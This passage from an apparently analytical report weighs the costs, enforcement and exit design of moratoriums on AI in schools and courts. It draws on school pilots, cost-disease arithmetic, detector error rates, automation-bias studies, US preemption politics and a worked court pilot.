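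Schools could use the pause to train teachers. New York requires a trained teacher to supervise each of its pilots, but the pilots will reach at most 17% of high-school pupils. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that because schools control AI only on campus, teaching pupils when not to use it may matter more than restricting it. He has a point, but he advises schools on AI for a living, and most high-school pupils in New York get only 90 minutes of AI lessons a year. That seems unlikely to change whether they use AI at home when an essay is due the next morning.

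Richard Buery, who runs the anti-poverty charity Robin Hood, called New York's ban too broad. He said teachers already use AI to make lessons for parents to use at home and to give pupils faster feedback on their work. New York still allows teachers to prepare materials with AI, so only his complaint about feedback has much force. Pupils who wait a week for corrections can keep practising their mistakes in the meantime.

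Schools that ban pupils from using AI may still get some of its benefit. In a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which Stanford researchers built on GPT-4, the AI suggested to human tutors what they might say next, and pupils never used it. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils from poorly served communities. Pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the tool, and the gain was 9 points for pupils whose tutors had previously had low ratings. New York could probably allow something similar under its present rule, although its schools would need human tutors to use it.

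### Who goes without

Rich families can pay for AI tutoring that state schools withhold. Alpha School, a private network that uses AI tutoring software and fits academic teaching into two hours a day, has a campus a few blocks from New York's City Hall. If AI tutoring works well, the moratorium will have widened the gap between Alpha's pupils and everyone else.

At home, pupils from different backgrounds may differ more in how they use AI than in whether they use it. The Pew Research Center found in autumn 2024 that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, including 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers and 22% of white teenagers. So poorer or minority pupils do not necessarily lack access to a chatbot, but they may lack a paid tutor, or a parent with time to sit beside them and insist that they try the problem first.

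The education scholar Kirkland (2026) argued against the policy in *AI moratorium is not protecting Black children*, published in the New York Amsterdam News, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership. The claim in his title is plausible given the Turkish trial, in which the plain chatbot was the version that did harm. New York's moratorium removes supervised tools from the classroom but leaves free, general chatbots on pupils' phones, so a child who uses AI only at home, alone, gets the worse of the two.

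However, the moratorium guarantees every child some hours a day of reading, writing and arithmetic without AI, which may help most the children who get no such practice elsewhere. It also keeps schools from replacing teachers with cheap software, which is most tempting where teachers are scarce. No published figures show which effect is larger. New York could at least report its results separately by race and family income.

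### What a year would have to measure

The design of the moratorium for younger pupils makes it almost impossible to evaluate. All of them lost access at once, so the city has no comparison group. It could compare this year's test scores with last year's, but it also restricted screen time in September, as did Los Angeles. If reading improves, nobody will know whether the moratorium or the screen-time limits caused it. The moratorium can't have had much effect in schools where hardly anyone used AI, but city officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much schools were using it beforehand, and they declined to publish a survey on the question.

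The high-school pilots could teach more, because most high-school pupils will not be in them. Suppose the city decided by lottery which classes got a tool, and wanted to detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The number of classes it would need on each side is about

J = 2 × (2.8/d)² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

where d is the gain, n is the number of pupils in a class and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. With 25 pupils in a class and r at 0.15, the city would need about 290 classes on each side, or some 7,250 pupils. It could test all five tools against one shared comparison group with about 36,000 pupils using them, well within its cap of 50,000.

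High schools in New York City apply for the pilots, and officials review each application on its merits. The city is not known to be using a lottery to choose among them. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers, so their pupils might have improved without the pilots. New York City Public Schools says it is still developing "a limited evaluation plan". Its standard software review covers privacy and security but does not yet check whether a product helps students learn. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which campaigned for a two-year pause, complained to K-12 Dive that the pilots lacked clear learning objectives and a way for families to opt in or out.

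Time is also short. A pupil who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week from mid-September to the end of March will have spent about six hours on it, a third of the time the Nigerian pupils got. If the panel finds no benefit, the reason may be that pupils used Quill too little. The state's tests for grades 3 to 8 take place in spring, so their results will probably arrive too late for a report due in April.

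Los Angeles has better data on what pupils do with its devices, because its software can record their use of each app to the second. Those data don't cover what pupils learn or what they do at home. The district also plans to survey parents, pupils and staff about how it should use AI (Yu, 2026, *LAUSD wants to hear from parents*). The survey can help make up for the lack of consultation in September, but it won't show whether 12-year-olds write better without a chatbot.

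To learn that, a district would have to test pupils on unaided work some months after they had used or gone without a tool, and ask them confidentially what they use at home. It would also need a comparison group. New York could have created one by choosing half of the 222 schools with Amira by lottery and letting them keep the AI features for a term. If either district lifts its moratorium, it could still create a comparison group by restoring access to some schools a term before the others.

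## What a shield costs and who pays

While a shield lasts, people miss the benefits AI would have brought them, such as a quicker ruling or better feedback on an essay. This loss doesn't appear in any budget, but it may be the largest one a shield causes, and it grows as AI improves outside the shielded area.

### Forgone benefits

Let B be the value of AI to the domain in the shield's first year, after subtracting any harm it would have done. Let g be the rate at which that value grows each year. A shield that lasts T years then costs

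B × [(1 + g)ᵀ − 1] / g

The table gives the total as a multiple of B.

| Shield ends after | No growth | 5% growth a year | 20% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 12.6 | 26.0 |

At 20% growth, the second five years of a shield cost two and a half times as much as the first five. Renewing a five-year shield is therefore a bigger decision than passing it, even if the wording is the same. If AI would have done more harm than good, B is negative and the shield is a gain.

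B is easy to exaggerate, because it should include only what the domain would have done with AI, and slow institutions do little at first. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the scale for public services as a whole. One scenario in its model of the European Union has the share of tasks done by machines in private firms rise by five percentage points. The economy grows by 11% if public services automate nothing and by 13.5% if they keep pace. Shielding all public services, about a fifth of the model's economy, would thus cost about 2.5% of original output every year. That is probably too high, since the model does not deduct the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Shielding criminal sentencing alone would cost a tiny fraction of that amount.

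The loss might not show up in the government's budget. If governments provide as many services as people want, the deficit in this scenario rises by 0.83% of output without public automation and by 0.92% with it. Automating public services raises income, but the extra income goes to owners of capital, and EU countries tax capital income at about 20%, compared with 37% for labour income. If governments instead keep services at their present level, automating them improves the budget.

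### Baumol's cost disease

A shielded service also becomes more expensive relative to other things, even if the service itself doesn't change. The economist William Baumol explained why in a paper on city finances, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and listeners don't want it played faster. Factory workers produce more each year, and their pay rises. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise too, and each performance costs more because they play no more music than before.

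If labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same, the cost of one unit is the wage divided by output per worker. Suppose productivity stands still in the shielded service and grows at rate r elsewhere. After t years, the service's cost relative to other things has multiplied by

(1 + r)ᵗ

With 5% annual growth, the relative cost rises to 1.6 times its starting level after ten years. With 20% growth, it rises to 6.2 times that level, though no large economy has grown that fast for a decade.

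Baumol expected some of these services to become luxuries and amateurs to take over others. Courts and state schools mostly depend on taxes, so voters must either pay more for them or accept fewer hearings and larger classes. If a country keeps buying services and goods in the same proportions, a growing share of its workers must move into services, and economic growth slows.

Baumol later became more optimistic. Econlib's *Baumol’s Cost Disease Comes to Britain* quotes him arguing that rising productivity elsewhere means people can still afford health care and education. That is true of a country as a whole, but it is less comforting to someone whose own income has not risen.

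### If AI holds wages down

Baumol assumed that money wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive part of the economy, but pointed out that his result for relative costs does not depend on this. If wages stayed flat, the service would cost the same as before while other things became cheaper.

But the result depends on labour being the only cost, and AI may change that. When machines do most of the work elsewhere in the economy, their owners can keep much of the gain. The price of a purely human service, measured in other goods, then follows real wages. If productivity grows by 20% a year but real wages grow by only 3%, the price after ten years is 1.3 times what it was, rather than 6.2 times, as it would be if wages kept pace with productivity. If real wages don't grow, the price stays the same.

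In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, where public services automate half as much as private firms, wages rise by 2.8% and the unit cost of public services rises by 1.5%. If the economy cannot add capital, wages fall by 9% to 10% and public services become cheaper.

Economists disagree about whether further automation will raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that it should do so in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, even as workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) predicts that wages will fall only if AI replaces workers more easily than existing estimates suggest. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), however, wages can stagnate in the long run because people doing the remaining work produce the data that AI uses to learn it.

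Stagnant wages would prevent the cost disease, but shielding would still mean forgoing the benefit of AI. A human ruling might cost no more than it does today while an AI ruling cost almost nothing. Litigants whose own pay had stagnated would find a lawyer as hard to afford as they do now.

### Who can leave

People who can pay for a service outside the shield avoid much of its burden. For example, two parties to a dispute can agree to hire a private arbitrator to decide it, and rules on AI in the courts need not apply to that arbitrator.

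The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations, opened an "AI arbitrator" to users in November 2025. The tool handles two-party construction disputes that need no live testimony, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It summarises each side's case, the parties correct the summary, and the tool drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

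The association says this saves 20–25% of the time and 35–45% of the cost, but Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had produced no awards by March 2026. One reason is that both sides must agree to use it, and whoever gains from delay, like the landlord in the small-claims example, has good reason to refuse.

This way out is also open to people who aren't rich, since the National Law Review reports that the system takes only claims of up to $25,000. Money may matter more in preparing a case. The association also sells a simulator that gives one side a confidential mock ruling on its own submissions. A company could use a tool like this to find weaknesses in its argument before facing a human judge, without its opponent knowing.

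Some people cannot leave, such as defendants in a criminal court, who have no private alternative. Those who do leave may also stop caring about the public service. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, state schools lose the people who would have fought hardest to improve them. Private AI tutoring could have the same effect.

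Courts can still limit the use of AI in arbitration, because a losing party may ask a judge to cancel an award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that cancelled an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. A government could also pay arbitration fees for people who cannot afford them, though it would then be subsidising a method it forbids its own judges to use.

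### Professional self-protection

A shield protects some people's income, but their support for it doesn't prove that it is bad. Conversable Economist (2026) recalls the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", after two groups that favoured legal limits on alcohol in the United States. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers made more money when legal sellers had to close.

Lizka Vaintrob, who studies how governments adopt AI, distinguishes five reasons people may keep doing a job that AI might do. Each reason would stop applying in a different way.

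| Why a human still does the job | What would change that |
|---|---|
| AI cannot do it well enough | Better AI |
| Nobody can easily check the AI's work or rule out a rare disaster | Better checks and a longer record |
| People want a human for its own sake | A change in what people want |
| The institution has not got round to using AI | Time, money and skilled staff |
| Rules deliberately protect human work | A political decision |

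Vaintrob warns that the categories blur, because the difficulty of checking AI can be an excuse for protecting jobs. One way to separate them is to ask members of a profession in advance what evidence would change their minds. Lawyers who object that chatbots invent cases should be willing to name an error rate at which they would drop the objection. If they raise a new objection each time AI overcomes the last one, they are probably objecting partly to protect their income.

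Occupational licensing, which forbids people to do a job without a government permit, is a rule of this kind with a long record. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compared occupations that some American states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued the licensed work more, but only enough to offset 80% of the increase in price. Overall, workers and customers lost about 12% of the value they had gained from the occupation.

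Workers bore 70% of that loss, mainly through the time they spent in compulsory training. People already in the job often support licensing anyway. Kleiner and Soltas point out that if new rules exempt them, the loss falls on those who enter later. A shield against AI is even more attractive to existing workers because it requires no extra training for anyone.

These results do not show that shields for lawyers or doctors enrich those professions at the public's expense. Every state licenses both professions, so there were no unlicensed states to compare, and when Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate from their other results, licensing such professions appears to do more good than harm. Licences are also an imperfect guide to shields, because a licence keeps out people with less training, while a shield may keep out a competitor that costs almost nothing. Customers could therefore lose much more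 from a bad shield than from a bad licence.

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) examined licensing laws for hundreds of occupations from 1870 to 2020. It found that a state was significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once its members had formed a state association. Among occupations regulated before 1940, rules came earlier where existing workers probably faced more competition. But the paper also concludes that concern for the public helped licensing spread.

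The two motives are hard to separate in a New York State bill that would make companies pay for damage caused by chatbots that act as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that chatbots should meet the same standard as a person, who would face criminal charges for posing as a doctor and making a patient ill. The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backs the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026).

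Critics in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accept that fake lawyers are a problem but say the bill covers far more than impersonation. According to the law firm Dechert, a company would remain liable even if it clearly told users they were talking to AI. That provision is hard to justify as a rule against impersonation. It might still protect people who trust bad advice despite the warning, but it would also encourage companies to refuse legal questions. Some users would then have to pay a lawyer or go without advice. The law could instead punish false claims to hold a licence and let people sue over careless advice on the same terms, regardless of who or what gave it. This would protect the public while doing less to support lawyers' fees.

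### The catch-up problem

When a shield ends, the domain may have to absorb several years of change at once. Vaintrob (2025) makes this argument in *The AI Adoption Gap* about the American federal government, which she thought was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. An agency that adopts AI gradually can train staff, test systems and correct mistakes while the stakes are low. If it waits, it may have to adopt AI in a hurry after a crisis or a change of president, with less expertise and less bargaining power with suppliers.

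She adds that a constant delay can produce a growing gap. If AI's ability doubled every year from a starting value of 1, an agency one year behind would trail by 1 point after the first year and by 8 after the fourth.

The time people need to catch up after a shield ends also adds to the forgone benefit. Suppose the benefit of AI in a domain grows by 20% a year, and people there get only half of it during the two years they need to learn to use AI. Without a shield, they learn in years one and two, when the benefit is smallest. A five-year shield moves the learning to years six and seven. This raises the benefit forgone because of the shield to 9.1 times the first-year benefit, from 7.4 times in the earlier table.

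However, late starters can buy tools that others have tested and avoid products that failed. If this let the domain skip the learning period entirely, the cost would fall to 6.3. Some early experience also goes out of date. A clerk who learned to catch a 2023 chatbot's mistakes, for example, may be looking for the wrong ones now. Vaintrob herself warns that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with the risks.

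Her argument is strongest for institutions that must deal with AI whether they use it or not. A court that keeps AI out of its own work will still receive AI-written filings and disputed recordings, so its judges need to understand the technology. They can practise on closed cases, where a mistake harms nobody. Federal agencies have begun to adopt AI faster, although Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that a few large agencies account for most of the use.

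### When slowness is worth paying for

Some of the apparent cost of a shield is part of what people want. Baumol observed that in some services the labour "is itself the end product". He gave teaching as an example, because people judge a school partly by how much of a teacher's time each pupil gets. A parent who wants a teacher to know their child wants the teacher to spend time with the child, and a machine can't reduce that time. Court hearings take time for a similar reason, since people in the experiments on AI judges thought a ruling was fairer if there had been a hearing first.

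People may also value human work for its own sake, as they do when they pay for a concert instead of playing a recording. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, predicts that as AI gets cheaper, pay will rise for work that draws on first-hand human experience. This supports the idea that such work will keep its value, but it also means that domains that rely on it will have to pay more. The best evidence of what people value is what they choose when both human and AI versions are available at their real cost, and a complete ban on AI prevents them from making that choice.

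Governments can avoid much of the expense by shielding the decision and leaving the paperwork open to AI. Suppose that deciding makes up 30% of a service's cost and paperwork the other 70%, and that AI makes the paperwork more productive as fast as the rest of the economy. With 20% growth and wages that keep pace, the relative cost after ten years is

0.3 × 6.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.6

instead of 6.2. By then the human part makes up nearly three-quarters of the cost, so the total is rising by about 14.5% a year, compared with 20% under a full shield. Opening the paperwork delays the cost disease by several years but does not cure it.

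The savings also depend on what AI does in the office. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, AI that helps teachers prepare lessons makes schools cheaper to run and reduces the deficit, because it makes teachers more productive without moving income to owners of capital. Governments may be tempted to keep cutting costs after AI has taken over the paperwork. If they cut until officials have time only for nominal approval, the public will be paying for a shield it no longer has.

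## Whether a shield can be enforced and ended

An authority can enforce a shield only where it controls something people need, such as a budget, a device, a signature or a room. Elsewhere it relies on goodwill, and some AI use will continue inside the domain or move just outside it despite the rule (leakage).

### Where a rule can take hold

| Point of control | What it can verify | What it misses |
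|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Which AI products the institution pays for | Free tools, and features that a supplier adds later |
| Official devices and accounts | Which sites and apps people open on them | Anything on a personal phone |
| Signatures and disclosure duties | Who answers for the work | Whether the statement is true |
| Inspection of records | Drafts, edit histories and logs from official systems | Text that someone produced elsewhere and typed in |
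| Supervised rooms | That a person worked without AI while someone watched | Everything before and after |

Personal devices avoid most of these checks. A phone on a mobile network bypasses the school's web filter, and small AI models can run on a laptop with no internet connection. The finished essay may also show little sign of AI use, since text has no marker as visible as the steel wheels on an Amish tractor.

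Rules that require people to disclose AI use depend on their honesty. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied 5,114 academic journals in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (2025). About 70% had adopted an AI policy, and most of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 that disclosed it. AI-assisted writing had grown about as much in journals with a policy as in those without. A signature is still useful for assigning blame, because a judge can punish a lawyer for signing a brief full of invented cases without having to prove where the cases came from.

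Supervision works much better but covers little of the work students do. At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, missed 94% of them. Holding the exams in a supervised hall would have prevented this, but nobody can supervise a term-long project. A school could grade only what pupils write in class and treat homework as practice. That would protect the grades, though pupils who let a chatbot do the practice would still learn less.

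### How reliably software detects AI text

The best detectors have become quite accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on short passages and on text that other software had reworked to seem human. It was the only one that could keep the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text. But the passages came from sources such as news, novels, reviews and résumés, so the result may not hold for a 12-year-old's homework.

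Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when schools check every essay. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100 of them, and a detector catches 90% of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags nine of the 900 essays written without AI, so one in 11 flags is wrong. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 of them, and one in three flags is wrong. A pupil who writes 30 essays a year without AI has a 26% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, if the errors are independent.

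They probably aren't independent, because some people's writing looks more like a machine's. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them on average, but made very few errors on essays by American eighth-graders. Those detectors are now old. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white teenagers. These are self-reports, and some may be untrue.

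Universities have punished students on the evidence of AI detectors. Australia's ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and it stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. In January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a student it had punished after a detector flagged his history essay.

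Detection may also get harder as AI writing improves. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023). Let A be the chance that a detector rates a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one, so that guessing gives 0.5. Let d measure how far apart the two kinds of writing are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

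A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

If d falls to 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. Pangram's results show that d was still large in 2025, and longer texts increase it, but no school can count on d staying large.

A detector's score is therefore a good enough reason to ask a pupil about an essay, but too weak to justify punishment by itself. A district that only wants to measure leakage can do so without accusing anybody. Each pupil privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and on tails says truthfully whether they used AI. A "yes" doesn't prove that a pupil used AI, because the coin may have come up heads. If a share y of pupils answers "yes", the true share who used AI is about 2y − 1. For example, if 62% of 2,000 pupils say "yes", about 24% used AI, give or take four percentage points.

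### When the signature means nothing

A web filter can't detect nominal approval, where a human signs off on a decision that a machine has in effect made. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm. It said the doctors, who formally made every decision, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the report.

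People also defer to machines when they have time to think. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
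| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from a chatbot. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85%, while those who received advice with errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists often gave accurate AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. How often a judge agrees with an AI therefore doesn't prove whether the judge is careful.

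One safeguard is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, which Italy's law does not require of its judges. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked them less. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried the decide-first method with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had committed to an answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The method therefore protects independent judgement, but it also leads people to reject some good advice.

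Planted errors measure scrutiny more directly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices them. A court could plant errors in AI drafts in the same way, provided a clerk removes each planted error before the ruling is issued.

### Rivals, vendors and national law

Pressure from rival jurisdictions is strongest where users can leave. Companies can choose another country's courts when they sign a contract, so a slow commercial court may lose business to a faster one. Suppliers can also undermine a rule by updating a product, as happened in Los Angeles when Google tied its search engine for schools to AI. A school district has the most power over a supplier before it signs, when it can demand the ability to turn AI off throughout the contract.

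National law could remove a local shield. In the United States, the first attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate struck a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). The vote was 99 to 1, and a similar attempt through a defence bill failed that December (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*).

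President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed agencies to consider withholding grants from states that enforce laws the administration opposes. It also called for a bill that would override such laws but exempt child safety rules and states' own purchase and use of AI. The order applies those exemptions only to the proposed bill, not to the lawsuits or grant conditions.

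In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state laws that restrict individuals' lawful use of AI, according to *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*, by the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE. Under the proposal, states could still set rules for their own use of AI, including in "services they provide like law enforcement and public education", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*.

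By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve state rules for people and organisations that use AI, as well as protections for minors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee in July. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and one of its sponsors wants a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

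The wording of the two proposals suggests the following answers, though no court has tested them.

| Shield | White House proposals | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A public school system's rule for its classrooms | Survives | Survives |
| A state court's rule for its own judges | Probably survives, as the state's own use | Survives |
| A state ban on AI election fakes | At risk if it restricts lawful use | Survives if it binds those who publish the fakes |
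| Illinois's 2025 ban on AI therapy | At risk, unless it counts as consumer protection | Survives if it binds those who offer the therapy |

The federal effort mainly threatens shields over private conduct. Election rules also face the free-speech objections that defeated California's law. For public institutions, the greater risk is losing grants. Legal pressure can also weaken a shield without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

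The administration mainly argues that 50 sets of state rules burden companies. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) reply that makers of cars, toys and drugs already cope with local rules, and that states can test different approaches and compare the results. The burden seems especially small for a school shield, because a company can comply by switching off a feature. But comparing results requires some states to measure what happens, and few have arranged to do so.

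### Dependence, and temporary rules that stay

Waiting too long can make a shield impractical. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain the development of advanced AI, including through dependence on it. As AI becomes part of the economy and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint grow and more people oppose it. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. He sees no clear point of no return, so he advises governments to act early.

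Barnett writes about the development of AI, and his plan would leave existing models in use, so his argument extends to courts and schools only by analogy. Some evidence suggests that professionals can come to depend on AI quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% a few months after it. The study was not a randomised trial, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But if skills fade that fast, a court that adopts AI drafting may soon struggle to return to its old method.

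The opposite worry is that a temporary rule never ends. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and promised a full assessment by 1990. The halt is still in force because it had a review date but no expiry date, and lifting it takes three-quarters of the votes. Many people are glad of that result, but it shows how much depends on whether a rule continues or lapses when nobody acts. Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops does have an expiry date, but Parliament has kept extending it.

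An authority therefore has to choose which mistake to guard against. If adoption would be hard to reverse, as with paperless voting machines, the rule should stay until someone makes the case for lifting it. If people can easily withdraw the AI, the rule should lapse unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

### Whether strict rules stop the wrong uses

In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao argue that it is too late for strict regulation of AI. They think AI is already so widespread that strict rules would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating wasteful or malicious ones.

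They are discussing AI regulation in general and give no figures, but the mechanism is familiar. Conscientious people obey a rule and others ignore it. Let G be the value of the good uses in a domain and H the harm from the bad ones, and suppose a rule stops a share p of the good uses and a share q of the bad ones. The rule is worth having only if

q × H > p × G

A shield that stops 90% of good uses of AI and 30% of bad ones is worthwhile only if the total harm from the bad uses would be more than three times the total benefit from the good ones. A school that bans AI in its own software may get roughly this result, since pupils can still use chatbots at home.

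The objection has less force where the authority controls the act it wants to protect. Holding exams in a hall prevents nearly all cheating with AI without hindering scientists. Requiring judges to reach a decision before reading an AI draft doesn't prohibit any use of AI. Klowden and Tao's argument is therefore strongest against broad bans that depend on people's honesty, and is a reason to limit shields to a few acts that someone can observe.

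### A worked example, from halt to exit

A hypothetical county court has six judges and handles 6,000 small claims a year. A company offers it software that reads the case file and drafts a ruling. The court announces an 18-month moratorium on such drafts but still allows AI for transcription and scheduling. On the first day, it publishes the conditions for lifting the moratorium, so that neither the company nor the judges can change them after seeing the test results. The state's judicial council appoints and pays a panel of retired judges from other counties to run the tests.

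| Months | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The software drafts rulings on 600 closed claims, and the panel marks drafts and original rulings without knowing which is which | The drafts have serious errors in at most two percentage points more cases than the judges' rulings |
| 7–12 | A lottery sends one new claim in three to the software, and clerks plant 100 errors in about 1,000 drafts | The judges catch at least 87 of the 100 |
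| 13–18 | The software drafts rulings on half of all claims | The judges pass a second test with planted errors, and appeals succeed no more often than in claims without drafts |

The panel can calculate how reliable these tests are. If judges make serious errors in 5% of cases, software with the same error rate has about a 94% chance of passing the first test, and software with twice that rate has about a 2% chance. In the second test, judges who catch only 80% of errors would have less than a 5% chance of reaching 87.

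During the pilot, each judge must enter a decision and the main reason for it before the software will show its draft. The system records the time of each step, so the panel can see whether anyone typed a token answer and then copied the draft. Clerks correct every planted error before an order goes out. Logs can't show whether a judge consulted a chatbot at home, and an anonymous survey of only six judges would reveal little, so the court has to rely on the judges' oath and on discipline for anyone caught.

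The court can publish an estimate of the judges' time lost to delay. If a draft saves a judge 15 minutes and deciding first takes five, using drafts for nine claims in ten would free about 900 hours a year. Each six-month extension would therefore lose the court about 450 hours.

If the software passes every test, the moratorium ends in month 18. If it fails one, the judicial council may extend the moratorium once, for six months, and must say which test the software failed. After that the moratorium lapses unless the council adopts a permanent ban through its ordinary procedure, with public comment. The judges cannot extend it themselves.

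Some protections continue after the exit. The court keeps one claim in ten, chosen by lottery, free of AI drafts so that judges stay in practice and the panel can still compare claims decided with and without them. The contract forbids the company from changing the model without notice, and the panel reruns the 600 closed claims on each new version. If a new version fails, or the judges start missing planted errors, the court returns to the last stage it passed.
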